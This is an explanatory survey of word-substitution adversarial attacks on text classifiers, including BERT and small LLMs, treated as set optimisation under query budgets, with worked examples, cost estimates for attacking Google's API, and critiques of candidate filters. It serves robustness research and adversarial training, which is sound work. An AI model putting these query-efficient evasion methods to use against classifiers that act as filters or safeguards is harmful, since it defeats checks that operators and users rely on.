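# Word substitution attacks on text classifiers as set optimisation under a query budget

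## Text classifiers, word substitutions and queries

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. A word substitution attack replaces a few words of a text so that the classifier changes its label but a human reader would not. Researchers run these attacks to measure how easily a classifier can be fooled and to produce training data that may make it harder to fool. The attacker has to search for replacements that work, but even a short text allows far more combinations than anyone could try, and testing each one requires a query to the classifier.

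Most such classifiers are neural networks. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving that a classifier withstands substitutions, outlines the standard design. The model turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding), and a deep network uses the sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every possible label. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a typical classifier on film reviews. It turns each word into 300 numbers. A recurrent network, which reads the vectors in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, produces an output after every word. The model averages these outputs and passes the average to a final layer.

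That final layer usually computes one raw score per label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. For example, raw scores of 1.27 for "negative" and 0 for "positive" become probabilities of 78% and 22%. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, so with two labels an attacker only has to raise the wrong label's probability above 50%.

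### Adversarial examples in text

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an input that is similar to an original one but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. Two research groups built such inputs against simple spam filters in 2004, before modern neural networks. Most of the later work concerned images, which are easy to attack because pixel values are continuous, so the attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

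Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and a reader can see every replacement. Worse, one replacement can change the correct answer. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies gender. Changing "she" to "he" will alter the prediction, but the new prediction is correct, so the attack is invalid. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a subtler case. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running but not that a girl is running, even though "girl" looks like a harmless replacement for "kid".

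The attacker aims to change the classifier's label without changing the text's meaning, as in a successful attack on the film-review classifier of Alzantot and colleagues. The original review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the model classified it as negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed the first two instances of "terrible" to "horrific" and the third to "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The model then classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence, although an English reader would still see it as negative.

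Human readers do not always give an altered text its original label, though. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with ten volunteers on the output of five newer attacks. On long reviews, the volunteers recovered the original label about 87% to 91% of the time for four of the five attacks. On one-sentence reviews, they did so between 63% and 70% of the time for all five. Some of those errors may come from reviews that were already hard to label, but a good part of the attacks counted as successful on short texts probably changed what the review said.

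### What the attacker can see

The classifier under attack is the victim model, and how much of it the attacker can see decides which methods are available.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. The gradient for a word's vector shows how a small change in that vector would affect the label probabilities, so the attacker can see at once which words matter. The gradient isn't enough to choose a replacement, though, because switching to another real word changes the vector by a larger jump. NIST describes white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against a worst-case adversary.

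An attacker who cannot see the model's internals can only send it texts and read the answers. A query is one text sent to the victim model, together with the answer it returns. In a score-based attack, the answer contains the probability or score of each label. If one replacement lowers the probability of "negative" from 78% to 70%, the label does not change, but the attacker learns that the replacement helped and can add others to it. In a label-only attack, which many papers call hard-label and NIST calls decision-based, the answer contains only the label. The same query would still return "negative", and the attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

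Guo and colleagues argue that label-only access is the realistic case because most commercial services do not return scores. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) agree in *PivotAttack*. But much of the theory and many of the best-known attacks assume the attacker can see scores.

### Why queries are scarce

NIST names reducing the number of queries as the primary challenge for attacks without inside access. One reason is that queries can cost money. Google sells sentiment analysis as an online service and, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing*, counts text in units of up to 1,000 characters, with the first 5,000 units free each month. Further units cost $1.00 per 1,000, according to O'Reilly. Google Cloud also limits use to 600 requests per minute and 800,000 per day.

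These limits hardly matter for a single text, but they become a problem with many. TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' attack, averaged 1,134 queries per long film review when attacking BERT, a widely used language model. The same number of queries to Google's service would take about two minutes and cost a little over a dollar, or twice that if the review fills two units. Attacking 1,000 reviews, the size of Jin and colleagues' test set, would cost more than $1,000, and just sending the queries would take more than 31 hours. Guo and colleagues add that sending many nearly identical texts may also reveal a real attack.

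People who test their own models have to spend computing time instead. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues took 43.5 seconds on one graphics card for each film review it successfully altered. At that speed, one pass over the 25,000 training reviews in their dataset would take more than twelve days. Adversarial training requires such a pass, because the developer generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. According to NIST, the method takes a lot of computation because the developer has to keep generating examples throughout training. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Searching for a Search Method* that a developer may reasonably prefer a faster attack for this purpose, even if it succeeds less often.

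Robustness testing also multiplies the computation needed. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five Bangla text classifiers on four datasets with five attacks, which makes 100 combinations before any retraining.

Researchers therefore often fix a query budget, the largest number of queries that the attack may make on one input text. Liang and colleagues mostly allow 100, and Guo and colleagues allow between 50 and 1,000, depending on the length of the texts. A success rate means very little without the budget, because a larger budget can raise it greatly. When Guo and colleagues tested TextFooler on short film reviews, it changed BERT's label for 13.7% of the texts with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150.

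### Measures, datasets and victim models

The attack success rate is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack whose predicted label the attack changes. If a model's accuracy falls from 90.9% to 13.6% under attack, the attack success rate is the drop divided by the starting accuracy, or about 85%.

The share of words changed is the number of replaced words divided by the total number of words in the text. In the "terrible acting" review, five of about forty words are replaced. Many attacks have an edit limit, which caps either this share or the number of changed words. Alzantot and colleagues set it at 20% for film reviews. The third common measure is the average number of queries per text, which Yoo and colleagues use as a proxy for running time. Researchers do not all average over the same texts.

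Studies of these attacks often use the same few datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, typically a couple of hundred words long, labelled positive or negative. Yelp contains customer reviews, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. MR contains single-sentence film reviews and SST-2 contains sentences averaging 17 words, both labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news items labelled as world, sports, business, or science and technology. In SNLI, a test of textual entailment, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

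Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT without a fixed query budget, and their results give a sense of the scale. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Average words per text | BERT accuracy before and after attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% → 4.0% | 96% | 18.5% | 60 |
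| MR | 20 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% → 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% → 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to text length, at five to eight per word. The longest reviews need the smallest share of their words changed, presumably because they give the attack more words to try replacing.

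The oldest victim model still in regular use is the LSTM, a recurrent network. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns general patterns of language from a large body of text before being trained for a particular task, and it processes all the words of a text together. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters.

Recent papers also attack large language models used as classifiers. The user can ask for a label in the prompt (zero-shot use) or first fine-tune the model, training it further on labelled examples. Guo and colleagues attack LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a small variant of GPT-4o, and Liang and colleagues attack Gemma 3 and a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. These models are all small or older, so results on them may not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026.

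Being larger and newer does not seem to protect a model by itself. With 100 queries per text on Yelp, the label-only attack of Liang and colleagues succeeded against BERT 9.7% of the time and against zero-shot Gemma 3 39.8% of the time. Against Qwen2.5, it succeeded 16.1% of the time in zero-shot use and 3.9% after fine-tuning. Both Qwen2.5 results come from the same underlying model, so training for the task looks like the more important factor.

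### Candidates first, then search

Zang and colleagues divide the attack into two steps that also fit most later methods. The attacker first builds a candidate set for each position in the text, containing the words allowed to replace the word there. These candidates may come from a thesaurus, from words with nearby vectors or from a language model. The attacker then searches among the texts that can be made by choosing at most one candidate at each position, which together form the search space.

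The candidate sets largely determine whether the altered text will keep its meaning. Building them usually takes no queries, because a dictionary or a separate set of word vectors does not involve the victim model. The search uses the query budget. Yoo and colleagues complain that researchers often change the candidate sets and the search at the same time. A looser choice of candidates raises the success rate even if the search is no better, so nobody can tell which change caused the improvement.

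Yoo and colleagues give the size of the search space as (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered texts for a text of W words with T candidates per word. Each position can take any of its candidates or keep the original word, and the subtraction removes the unaltered text. A 20-word film review with ten candidates per word has about 6.7 × 10²⁰ altered texts. Guo and colleagues set budgets of 50, 100 and 150 queries for reviews of that length.

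## The attack written as the choice of a set

An attacker with a candidate set for each position must still choose which words to replace and which candidates to use. Researchers have formulated this choice as an optimisation problem in several ways. Three of these formulations lead to the same best text, but they differ in how the work is counted, and a guarantee for one does not always hold for another.

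Suppose the text is "I love this movie". The candidates for "love" are "like" and "favor", the candidates for "movie" are "film" and "picture", and the other two words have none. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this sentence and these candidates, but the scores below are invented. Each score is the probability that a victim model might give to the wrong label, "negative", and the predicted label flips when the score is above 0.50.

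| | movie (kept) | film | picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **love (kept)** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **like** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| **favor** | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Only one of the eight altered texts, "I favor this picture", flips the label, although "favor" and "picture" are the weaker choices for their positions when the attacker tries each word alone. The best single replacements for those positions, "like" and "film", reach only 0.40 together.

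### Choosing words, substitutes or positions

In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) give each position a set containing the original word and its candidate substitutes. The attacker picks one word from every set, so the search space is the product of the sets. In the paper's example, the four sets have 1, 3, 1 and 3 members, which gives nine possible texts, including the original.

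Lee and colleagues use this count to criticise greedy attacks that visit the positions in a fixed order, try the candidates at each one and keep the best. Such an attack examines at most one text per candidate, plus the original. That is at most five texts in the example, and at most 201 out of about 6.7 × 10²⁰ for a 20-word review with ten candidates per word. The attack therefore misses almost all the possible texts, but it also needs few queries because it examines so few.

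Liu and colleagues choose a set of substitutes. They put all the candidates into one pool, V, which in the example is {like, favor, film, picture}, and the attacker selects a subset S of it. The empty set stands for the original text and {favor, picture} for the successful attack. A position can hold only one word, so S may contain at most one member of each position's candidate set Bᵢ:

|S ∩ Bᵢ| ≤ 1 for every position i.

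The partition constraint allows at most one substitute per position. The pool of four words has 16 subsets, and nine of them obey it. If a word is a candidate at two positions, Liu and colleagues attach the position number to it, so that "2_like" and "4_like" count as different elements. Every allowed subset corresponds to exactly one text in the product used by Lee and colleagues, so the two versions differ only in notation. The set notation is useful because mathematicians have spent decades studying how to maximise set functions.

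Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, choose a set of positions instead. Let g(T) be the score of the text that a set T of substitutes produces. For a set S of positions, Lei and colleagues define

f(S) = the largest g(T) over all allowed T that change only words in S.

The attacker then looks for the best set S of at most m positions. In the example, "love" is position 2 and "movie" is position 4. With no changes, f(∅) = 0.10. Changing position 2 gives f({2}) = 0.30, changing position 4 gives f({4}) = 0.25, and changing both gives f({2, 4}) = 0.60. If at most m words may change, the best set of positions and the best set of substitutes produce the same text.

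The two functions behave differently as their sets grow. The function f is monotone, meaning that adding a position to the set never decreases it. This follows from the definition, because an attacker who is allowed to change an extra word can also leave it unchanged.

The function g, by contrast, can decrease when a substitution is added. Liu and colleagues assign the value 0 to any set that breaks the partition constraint, so adding "favor" to {like} lowers the value from 0.30 to 0. An allowed addition can also lower the value. For example, replacing "bad" with "awful" in a negative review might make a classifier more certain of the correct label. No allowed addition lowers the score in the invented example, but a real classifier need not behave that way. The guarantees for greedy search depend on whether a function is monotone and whether it is submodular, so readers have to check which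 function a theorem covers.

All three versions also assume that the candidate sets stay the same during the attack. In TextFooler they can change, because the attack compares whole sentences when it filters candidates, so an earlier replacement can affect which later ones pass. Lee and colleagues built a variant that computes every set once from the original text. Across seven pairings of dataset and victim model, its success rate differed from TextFooler's by at most 0.7 percentage points. Keeping the sets fixed therefore seems to have little effect on the success rate, at least for this attack.

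### How many queries one value takes

Computing g for one set of substitutes takes one query, but computing f for one set of positions can take many, because it requires a search over the substitutes at those positions. To establish that f({2, 4}) is 0.60, the attacker has to compare all nine texts in the table. With T candidates at every position, a set of s positions gives (T + 1)ˢ texts to compare.

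In each round, the attack by Lei and colleagues uses gradients to pick the five words that seem to matter most, tries every combination of their substitutes and keeps the best. With 15 substitutes per word and the option of leaving each word unchanged, one round covers up to 16⁵ = 1,048,576 texts. Filters for meaning and grammar can lower that number by shortening the lists of substitutes. Lei and colleagues had white-box access and could run the classifier themselves, but an attacker paying Google's price would spend over $1,000 on a single round of that size.

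Lei and colleagues state that, if f is submodular, greedy search comes close to the best solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. This is true if each evaluation of f counts as one step, but the number of queries may grow faster, because a single evaluation can amount to solving the whole problem. This happens when f is evaluated on the set of all positions and there is no limit on the number of changes.

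Suppose that a 20-word text has 15 candidate substitutes for each word, and the attacker adds one position at a time while computing f exactly. The first step takes 20 × 15 = 300 altered texts. The second combines the chosen position with each of the other 19, and each pair requires 15 × 15 = 225 new texts, or 4,275 in total. The third step takes another 64,800, because the attacker must try every untried combination of substitutes at the two chosen positions and each possible third.

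Attacks with a small query budget avoid this by fixing the substitute as soon as they choose a position. The second step then takes only 19 × 15 = 285 texts, but the attacker is doing greedy search on g. In the example, greedy search on f first picks position 2, then adds position 4 and finds "I favor this picture" at 0.60. Greedy search on g first fixes "like", then adds "film" and stops at 0.40. The search on f does better because it reconsiders "like", which takes extra queries.

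### What the attacker tries to raise

The score in the example is the probability of one wrong label. This objective suits a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, and a common objective is one minus the probability of the true label. Liu et al. report that Alzantot et al. and Zang et al. used the targeted objective, while TextFooler uses the untargeted one.

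Lee and colleagues use a score margin. They take the highest raw score of any wrong label and subtract the raw score of the true label:

margin = max over wrong labels y′ of score(y′) − score(y).

The attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero. Under softmax, the margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities.

With two labels, all three objectives rank the texts in the same order, because the probability of the wrong label is one minus the probability of the true one, and the margin rises with it. With more labels, the objectives can disagree. For example, suppose a model sorts a sports article into one of four topics. One altered version gets 0.40 for sports and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the other topics. A second gets 0.45 for sports and 0.46, 0.05 and 0.04 for the others. The untargeted objective, one minus the probability of the true label, is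 0.60 for the first version and 0.55 for the second, so it ranks the first higher even though only the second changes the predicted label. The margin is about −0.29 for the first and +0.02 for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

An attacker rarely needs the highest score. Liu and colleagues stop every search as soon as the label changes, which may leave much better texts unexamined. Lei and colleagues instead continue until the target label's probability reaches 0.7, a threshold that even the best text in the example would not meet.

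A label-only attack cannot use any of these objectives, so many such attacks start with a heavily altered text that already flips the label and then try to reduce the changes.

Reducing the number of changes is a way to approach the reverse problem of finding the fewest changes that flip the label. Lee and colleagues state this problem formally as minimising the number of changed words, subject to a margin of at least zero. An attacker who could always find the best text for a given limit could solve the reverse problem by starting with a limit of one word and raising it by one until the label flipped. In the example, one change reaches at most 0.30 and two reach 0.60, so the answer is two. In practice, Lee and colleagues' attack first looks for any text that flips the label, then uses further queries to reduce the number of changes.

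Changing fewer words does not always preserve more of the meaning, since one badly chosen word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Guo and colleagues therefore maximise a quality measure that combines similarity to the original with fluency, subject to the condition that the label changes. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses the same candidate-set notation as Liu and colleagues but tracks the attack score, the number of replaced words and the similarity to the original as separate quantities. When quality is part of the objective, two attacks that both flip the label can have very different objective values.

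### Why nobody computes the best attack

Finding the best text is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Lei and colleagues prove this with a reduction from subset sum, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. They turn any case of subset sum into an attack on a specially built classifier, so a fast method for finding the best attack would also solve subset sum quickly.

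Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. The text has one word for each number, and each word has one substitute. An original word's vector is its number followed by zeros, and a substitute's vector is all zeros. The classifier adds up the vectors and gives a higher score the closer the total is to 11, for example minus the squared distance. Replacing a word therefore removes its number from the total.

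The attacker gets the highest possible score, 0, by replacing the word for 5 and keeping 3 and 8, which add up to 11. If the target were 10, the closest total would still be 11 and the best score would be −1, so no selection could add up to 10. Finding the best score therefore answers the subset-sum question. (The appendix by Lei and colleagues writes a maximum of the squared distance, but the argument requires a minimum.) In this construction, the attacker may change every word.

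Liu and colleagues instead cite a 1977 result from a paper about where to locate bank accounts. They apply it to a more general problem, in which the attacker can select several elements from each position's set. A special case of a hard problem can be easy, so this result alone does not show that word substitution is hard. The proof by Lei and colleagues is more direct because it holds even when each word has only one substitute.

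NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the proof uses a classifier constructed to make the problem hard. Real classifiers can be easy to fool, as TextFooler's success rates show. The proof is also about computing time, and it applies even to an attacker who knows all the classifier's parameters. An attacker who can only send queries and knows nothing about how the classifier behaves would also have to try every text to be sure that none flips the label, since any untried text could be the only one that does.

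That is possible when the search space is small. Liu and colleagues enumerated every possible text for one sentence from SST-2 to compare their search with the true optimum. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) describes a systematic method that goes through the positions in order and extends every combination so far with every candidate at the next position. This always finds the best text, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. The paper's faster version keeps only the K most promising texts at each step, so it may miss the best one. If the texts in the example are ranked by score, the search with K = 1 drops "favor" at the first step and ends at 0.40. With K = 2, it keeps both "like" and "favor" and finds the text at 0.60.

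### Candidate sets, edit limit and query budget

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs several existing label-only attacks one after another on the same text and states the attacker's limits explicitly. The attacker must make the classifier mislabel the text while changing at most 10% of the words (the edit limit), keeping a similarity score of at least 0.9, and using no more than 1,000 queries (the query budget). The attacker also limits the size of the candidate sets before the search begins. The edit limit, the query budget and the candidate set size can each make an attack fail, but for different reasons.

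The candidate sets determine which texts are in the search space. If "favor" were missing from the example, the best remaining text would score 0.40, and no number of queries would flip the label. Lee and colleagues seem to have hit such a limit when they attacked BERT on short film reviews, using candidates from HowNet, a database that describes words by their units of meaning. Their search and the older one by Zang and colleagues both succeeded on 90.9% of the reviews, although the older search used an average of 6,299 queries and theirs used 403. Most of the other reviews probably had no successful text in the search space. With candidates from word vectors, the search by Lee and colleagues succeeded on 95.7%.

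Liu and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than ten words from their test data, partly because some very short texts may have no successful substitution, which would make a comparison of search methods meaningless.

The edit limit rules out texts that the candidate sets would allow. Liu and colleagues count an attack as a failure if it changes more than 25% of the words. In a four-word text that allows one replacement, so the example would fail at 0.30. Lei and colleagues raised the limit from 5% to 20% of the words while keeping the candidates and the search the same. Against a convolutional network, an older type of classifier that looks at short runs of words, their success rate rose from 20.7% to 55.9% on Yelp reviews and from 12.9% to 45.3% on emails labelled as spam or not spam.

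A percentage limit is much stricter for short texts because the attacker can only replace whole words. Under a 10% limit, the attacker cannot change any word in a sentence of fewer than ten words. Chen and colleagues also tested limits from 3% to 12% on SST-2 and on a set of longer texts from Yahoo. At 3%, a text needs at least 34 words before the attacker can change one, and SST-2 sentences are much shorter than that on average. A low success rate near 3% is therefore very weak evidence about the classifier or the search.

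An edit limit also shrinks the search space, though not enough to make exhaustive search practical. A 20-word review with ten candidates per word has 19,201 possible texts, counting the original, if at most two words may change, and about 49.6 million if at most four may change.

The query budget limits how much of the search space the attacker can examine but doesn't change the space itself. If an attacker tries the eight altered texts in the example in random order, the chance of finding the successful one is 50% with a budget of four queries and 100% with eight. Search methods aim to choose a better order, so their differences show most clearly under a limit on queries. Guo and colleagues make the budget a formal constraint of the problem and count every query towards it, including those that label-only attacks use to find their first successful text.

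## Which words may replace a word

The earlier example assumed that "like" and "favor" could replace "love". A real attack needs a program that finds candidate replacements for any word in any text, and every common source of candidates also returns many words that are not synonyms. Attacks therefore filter the candidates, but some bad ones still get through. Researchers disagree about how many successful attacks expose real mistakes by the classifier.

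### Sources of candidates

WordNet is a lexical database of English that lists the senses of each word and the synonyms for each sense. PWWS, an attack from 2019, puts the synonyms for all of a word's senses into one candidate set. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) uses the sentence "I highly recommend it" to show the problem with this. The synonym of "recommend" is "commend" when it means expressing a good opinion, but "urge" or "advocate" when it means pushing for something. PWWS accepts all three, but only "commend" suits a film review.

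Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items with which PWWS had fooled BERT. Only 20% of the 26,600 replacements matched the original word's sense, while 75% had a different one. Software identified the senses and may have made mistakes, so the true shares could differ. According to Zang and colleagues, WordNet also lacks synonyms for some words, including "pie" and many proper nouns.

Word vectors can supply as many candidates as the attacker wants. A program learns a word's ordinary vector from the words that often appear near it in a large body of text. "Good" and "bad" both appear after "very" and before "film", so their vectors are close together although the words are opposites. An attack on a sentiment classifier might therefore reverse a review's meaning by replacing "good" with its nearest neighbour.

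*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes a correction to word vectors that many attacks use. The method takes existing vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms, then adjusts the vectors to minimise a loss with three terms. The first term pushes antonyms apart, the second pulls synonyms together, and the third preserves the original distances between neighbouring words. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) explains that, because of the third term, a word's neighbours tend to move with it. The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

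Attacks usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest words and requires a cosine of at least 0.5. Alzantot and colleagues take the eight nearest and limit the squared distance to 0.5 instead. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show how to convert one limit into the other. For vectors u and v of length 1, at an angle θ,

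‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A squared distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.75, so TextFooler's limit is much looser.

HowNet describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 units of meaning, called sememes. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. On SST-2, this rule gives 11.0 candidates per word on average, compared with 3.1 from WordNet and 3.3 from the method of Alzantot and colleagues. But words with the same sememes can mean different things. HowNet's candidates for "pie" include "cheese" and "popcorn", presumably because it labels them all as little more than food.

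A masked language model predicts words that are missing from a text, which is one of the tasks on which Google trained BERT. An attack can use these predictions as candidates. If the attacker hides "cat" in "I like the cat", though, "dog" fits just as well. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) gives this example to explain why its method leaves the word visible, which also means that one run of the model covers every position. *BAE* (2020) introduced a similar attack that, according to Ahmed and colleagues, does hide the word. (Chiang and Lee describe the two attacks the other way round.)

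The table combines two comparisons, so neither word has a list from every source. Each list for "team" is a selection from about 30 candidates.

| Source | "pie", in "She breaks the pie dish" | "team", in "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | none | no list |
| Counter-fitted vectors | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake | squad, group, panel, machine, appliance, chore |
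| HowNet | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, break, cake, pizza, chocolate and 55 more | no list |
| BERT, word hidden | no list | group, company, sponsor, rocket, planet, blog |
| BERT, word visible | no list | crew, group, club, firm, weekend, button |

"Shoemaker" probably became a candidate because "cobbler" can mean either a shoemaker or a fruit dessert. TextFooler could have used "squad" in the headline about a private space flight, but it produced "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

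Chiang and Lee counted the synonyms in lists of candidate replacements. Among 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. BERT produced fewer synonyms in the right sense, averaging 0.14 when the original word was visible and 0.08 when it was hidden. These figures probably understate the number of acceptable replacements, because Chiang and Lee counted only WordNet synonyms. By that standard, "tart" and "cheesecake" are no better replacements for "pie" than "shoemaker". Still, the lists contain many words that no reader would accept.

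### Large language models as a source

A large language model can also suggest synonyms. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) asks for a fixed number per word and filters them. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses a simpler attack as one of its comparisons, in which the attacker tells the model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, checks whether the label has changed, and tries up to twenty times. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several language models together on the altered text. When a model rewrites the whole text at once, there are no separate candidate sets to search, so the set formulation describes the attack poorly.

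Recent papers still use older sources of candidate words. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that combine images and text, takes candidates from counter-fitted vectors and uses a masked language model only for words without one. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine WordNet with vector similarity in *CluCERT*, a method for proving robustness. They object that large language models are slow to produce replacements and that earlier work did not verify those replacements.

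Their own example shows that whether two words are synonyms is also a matter of judgement. They replace "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delayed flights and treat the two as near-synonyms. But a polite response may do nothing for the passengers, so a reader could reasonably find the new sentence less positive.

Attackers may have fewer sources of replacement words outside English. Ahmed and colleagues note that resources like WordNet are scarce for Bangla, and their word-swap attack relies on a multilingual masked language model.

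### Filters on one word and on the whole text

Some filters apply to one position at a time. Attacks often leave stop words such as "the" and "of" unchanged. *Semantic Stealth* (2024) describes this step in BERT-Attack, which also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. Another common filter requires the replacement to be the same part of speech, although TextFooler lets nouns and verbs replace each other. A filter can also require a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement.

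An attacker can apply all these filters before the search if the program determines parts of speech from the original text. The filters shrink the candidate sets, but the attacker can still combine the remaining candidates freely.

Other filters apply to the whole text. A sentence encoder turns a passage into one vector, and the attack requires a minimum cosine between the vectors of the original and altered passages. Perplexity is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probabilities. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a language-model filter that excludes words that do not fit their surroundings. A grammar checker can also reject an altered text.

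These filters can reject a combination of replacements even when each one passes alone, so the allowed texts are no longer the full product of the candidate sets. Suppose the minimum similarity is 0.90. Replacing "love" with "like" might give 0.94 and replacing "movie" with "film" 0.93, but making both changes might give 0.88. The filter would then reject the pair, even though the partition constraint allows it.

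Two changes can be acceptable together even if neither is acceptable alone. If the original text is "the kid runs", a grammar checker should reject "the kids runs" and "the kid run" but accept "the kids run". An attack that makes one change at a time and checks each step will never reach the acceptable text. Under the partition constraint alone, removing a change from an allowed text always leaves another allowed text, but this no longer holds once a grammar filter is added.

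A filter's details affect how strongly positions depend on each other. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler's sentence encoder compares only the new word and the seven words on either side. Changes more than seven words apart therefore do not affect each other's similarity scores, so most pairs of positions in a long review remain independent.

The choice of comparison text matters even more. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that TextFooler compared each new version with the previous one, so the text could drift away from the original in small steps. TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so in the worst case two steps reduce the similarity to the original to 0.54, and three reduce it to 0.07. Under this rule, the filter can also accept a set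 of substitutes made in one order and reject the same set made in another.

Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original text, so versions of the attack may differ. When Hauser and colleagues made every comparison use the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Removing the sentence filter raised the initial rates only to 89% and 91%, so the filter had hardly restricted the attack when it compared with the changing text. That weak restriction may also explain why Lee and colleagues could fix TextFooler's candidate sets in advance with so little effect.

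### How well the filters work

Similarity scores contain some information about meaning. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a replacement when its word or sentence similarity was higher. But Chiang and Lee found that the scores fail to detect the most common kinds of error. They measured how well a minimum word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It was 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". Raising the minimum similarity therefore tends to keep changes of word form, which are often ungrammatical.

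Sentence encoders did little better. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items with random common words, and the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Many attacks set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower, so the filter can barely separate good changes from bad ones.

The grammar checker LanguageTool also missed most errors in a simple test. Chiang and Lee put wrong verb forms into 1,039 sentences, an average of 4.37 per sentence, and the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

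### When the new label is correct

An example from Morris and colleagues makes it hard to accept Jin and colleagues' claim that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people assign. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the negative label.

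Morris and colleagues tested whether such cases were typical. They took 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset and showed ten crowd workers the original and altered versions of each passage side by side. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required.

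Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two long passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Earlier studies that asked people about similarity may therefore have judged word substitutions too favourably.

Morris and colleagues then collected ratings at different levels of similarity. They chose limits at which people generally agreed that the meaning survived, which were a cosine of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They put both limits into TextFooler, added LanguageTool and attacked BERT again. The last column of the table shows the results without the word-vector filter but with the other two. MNLI is another entailment dataset.

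| Dataset | Meaning rating, original → strict filters | Attack success rate, original → strict filters | Success rate without the word-vector filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% |
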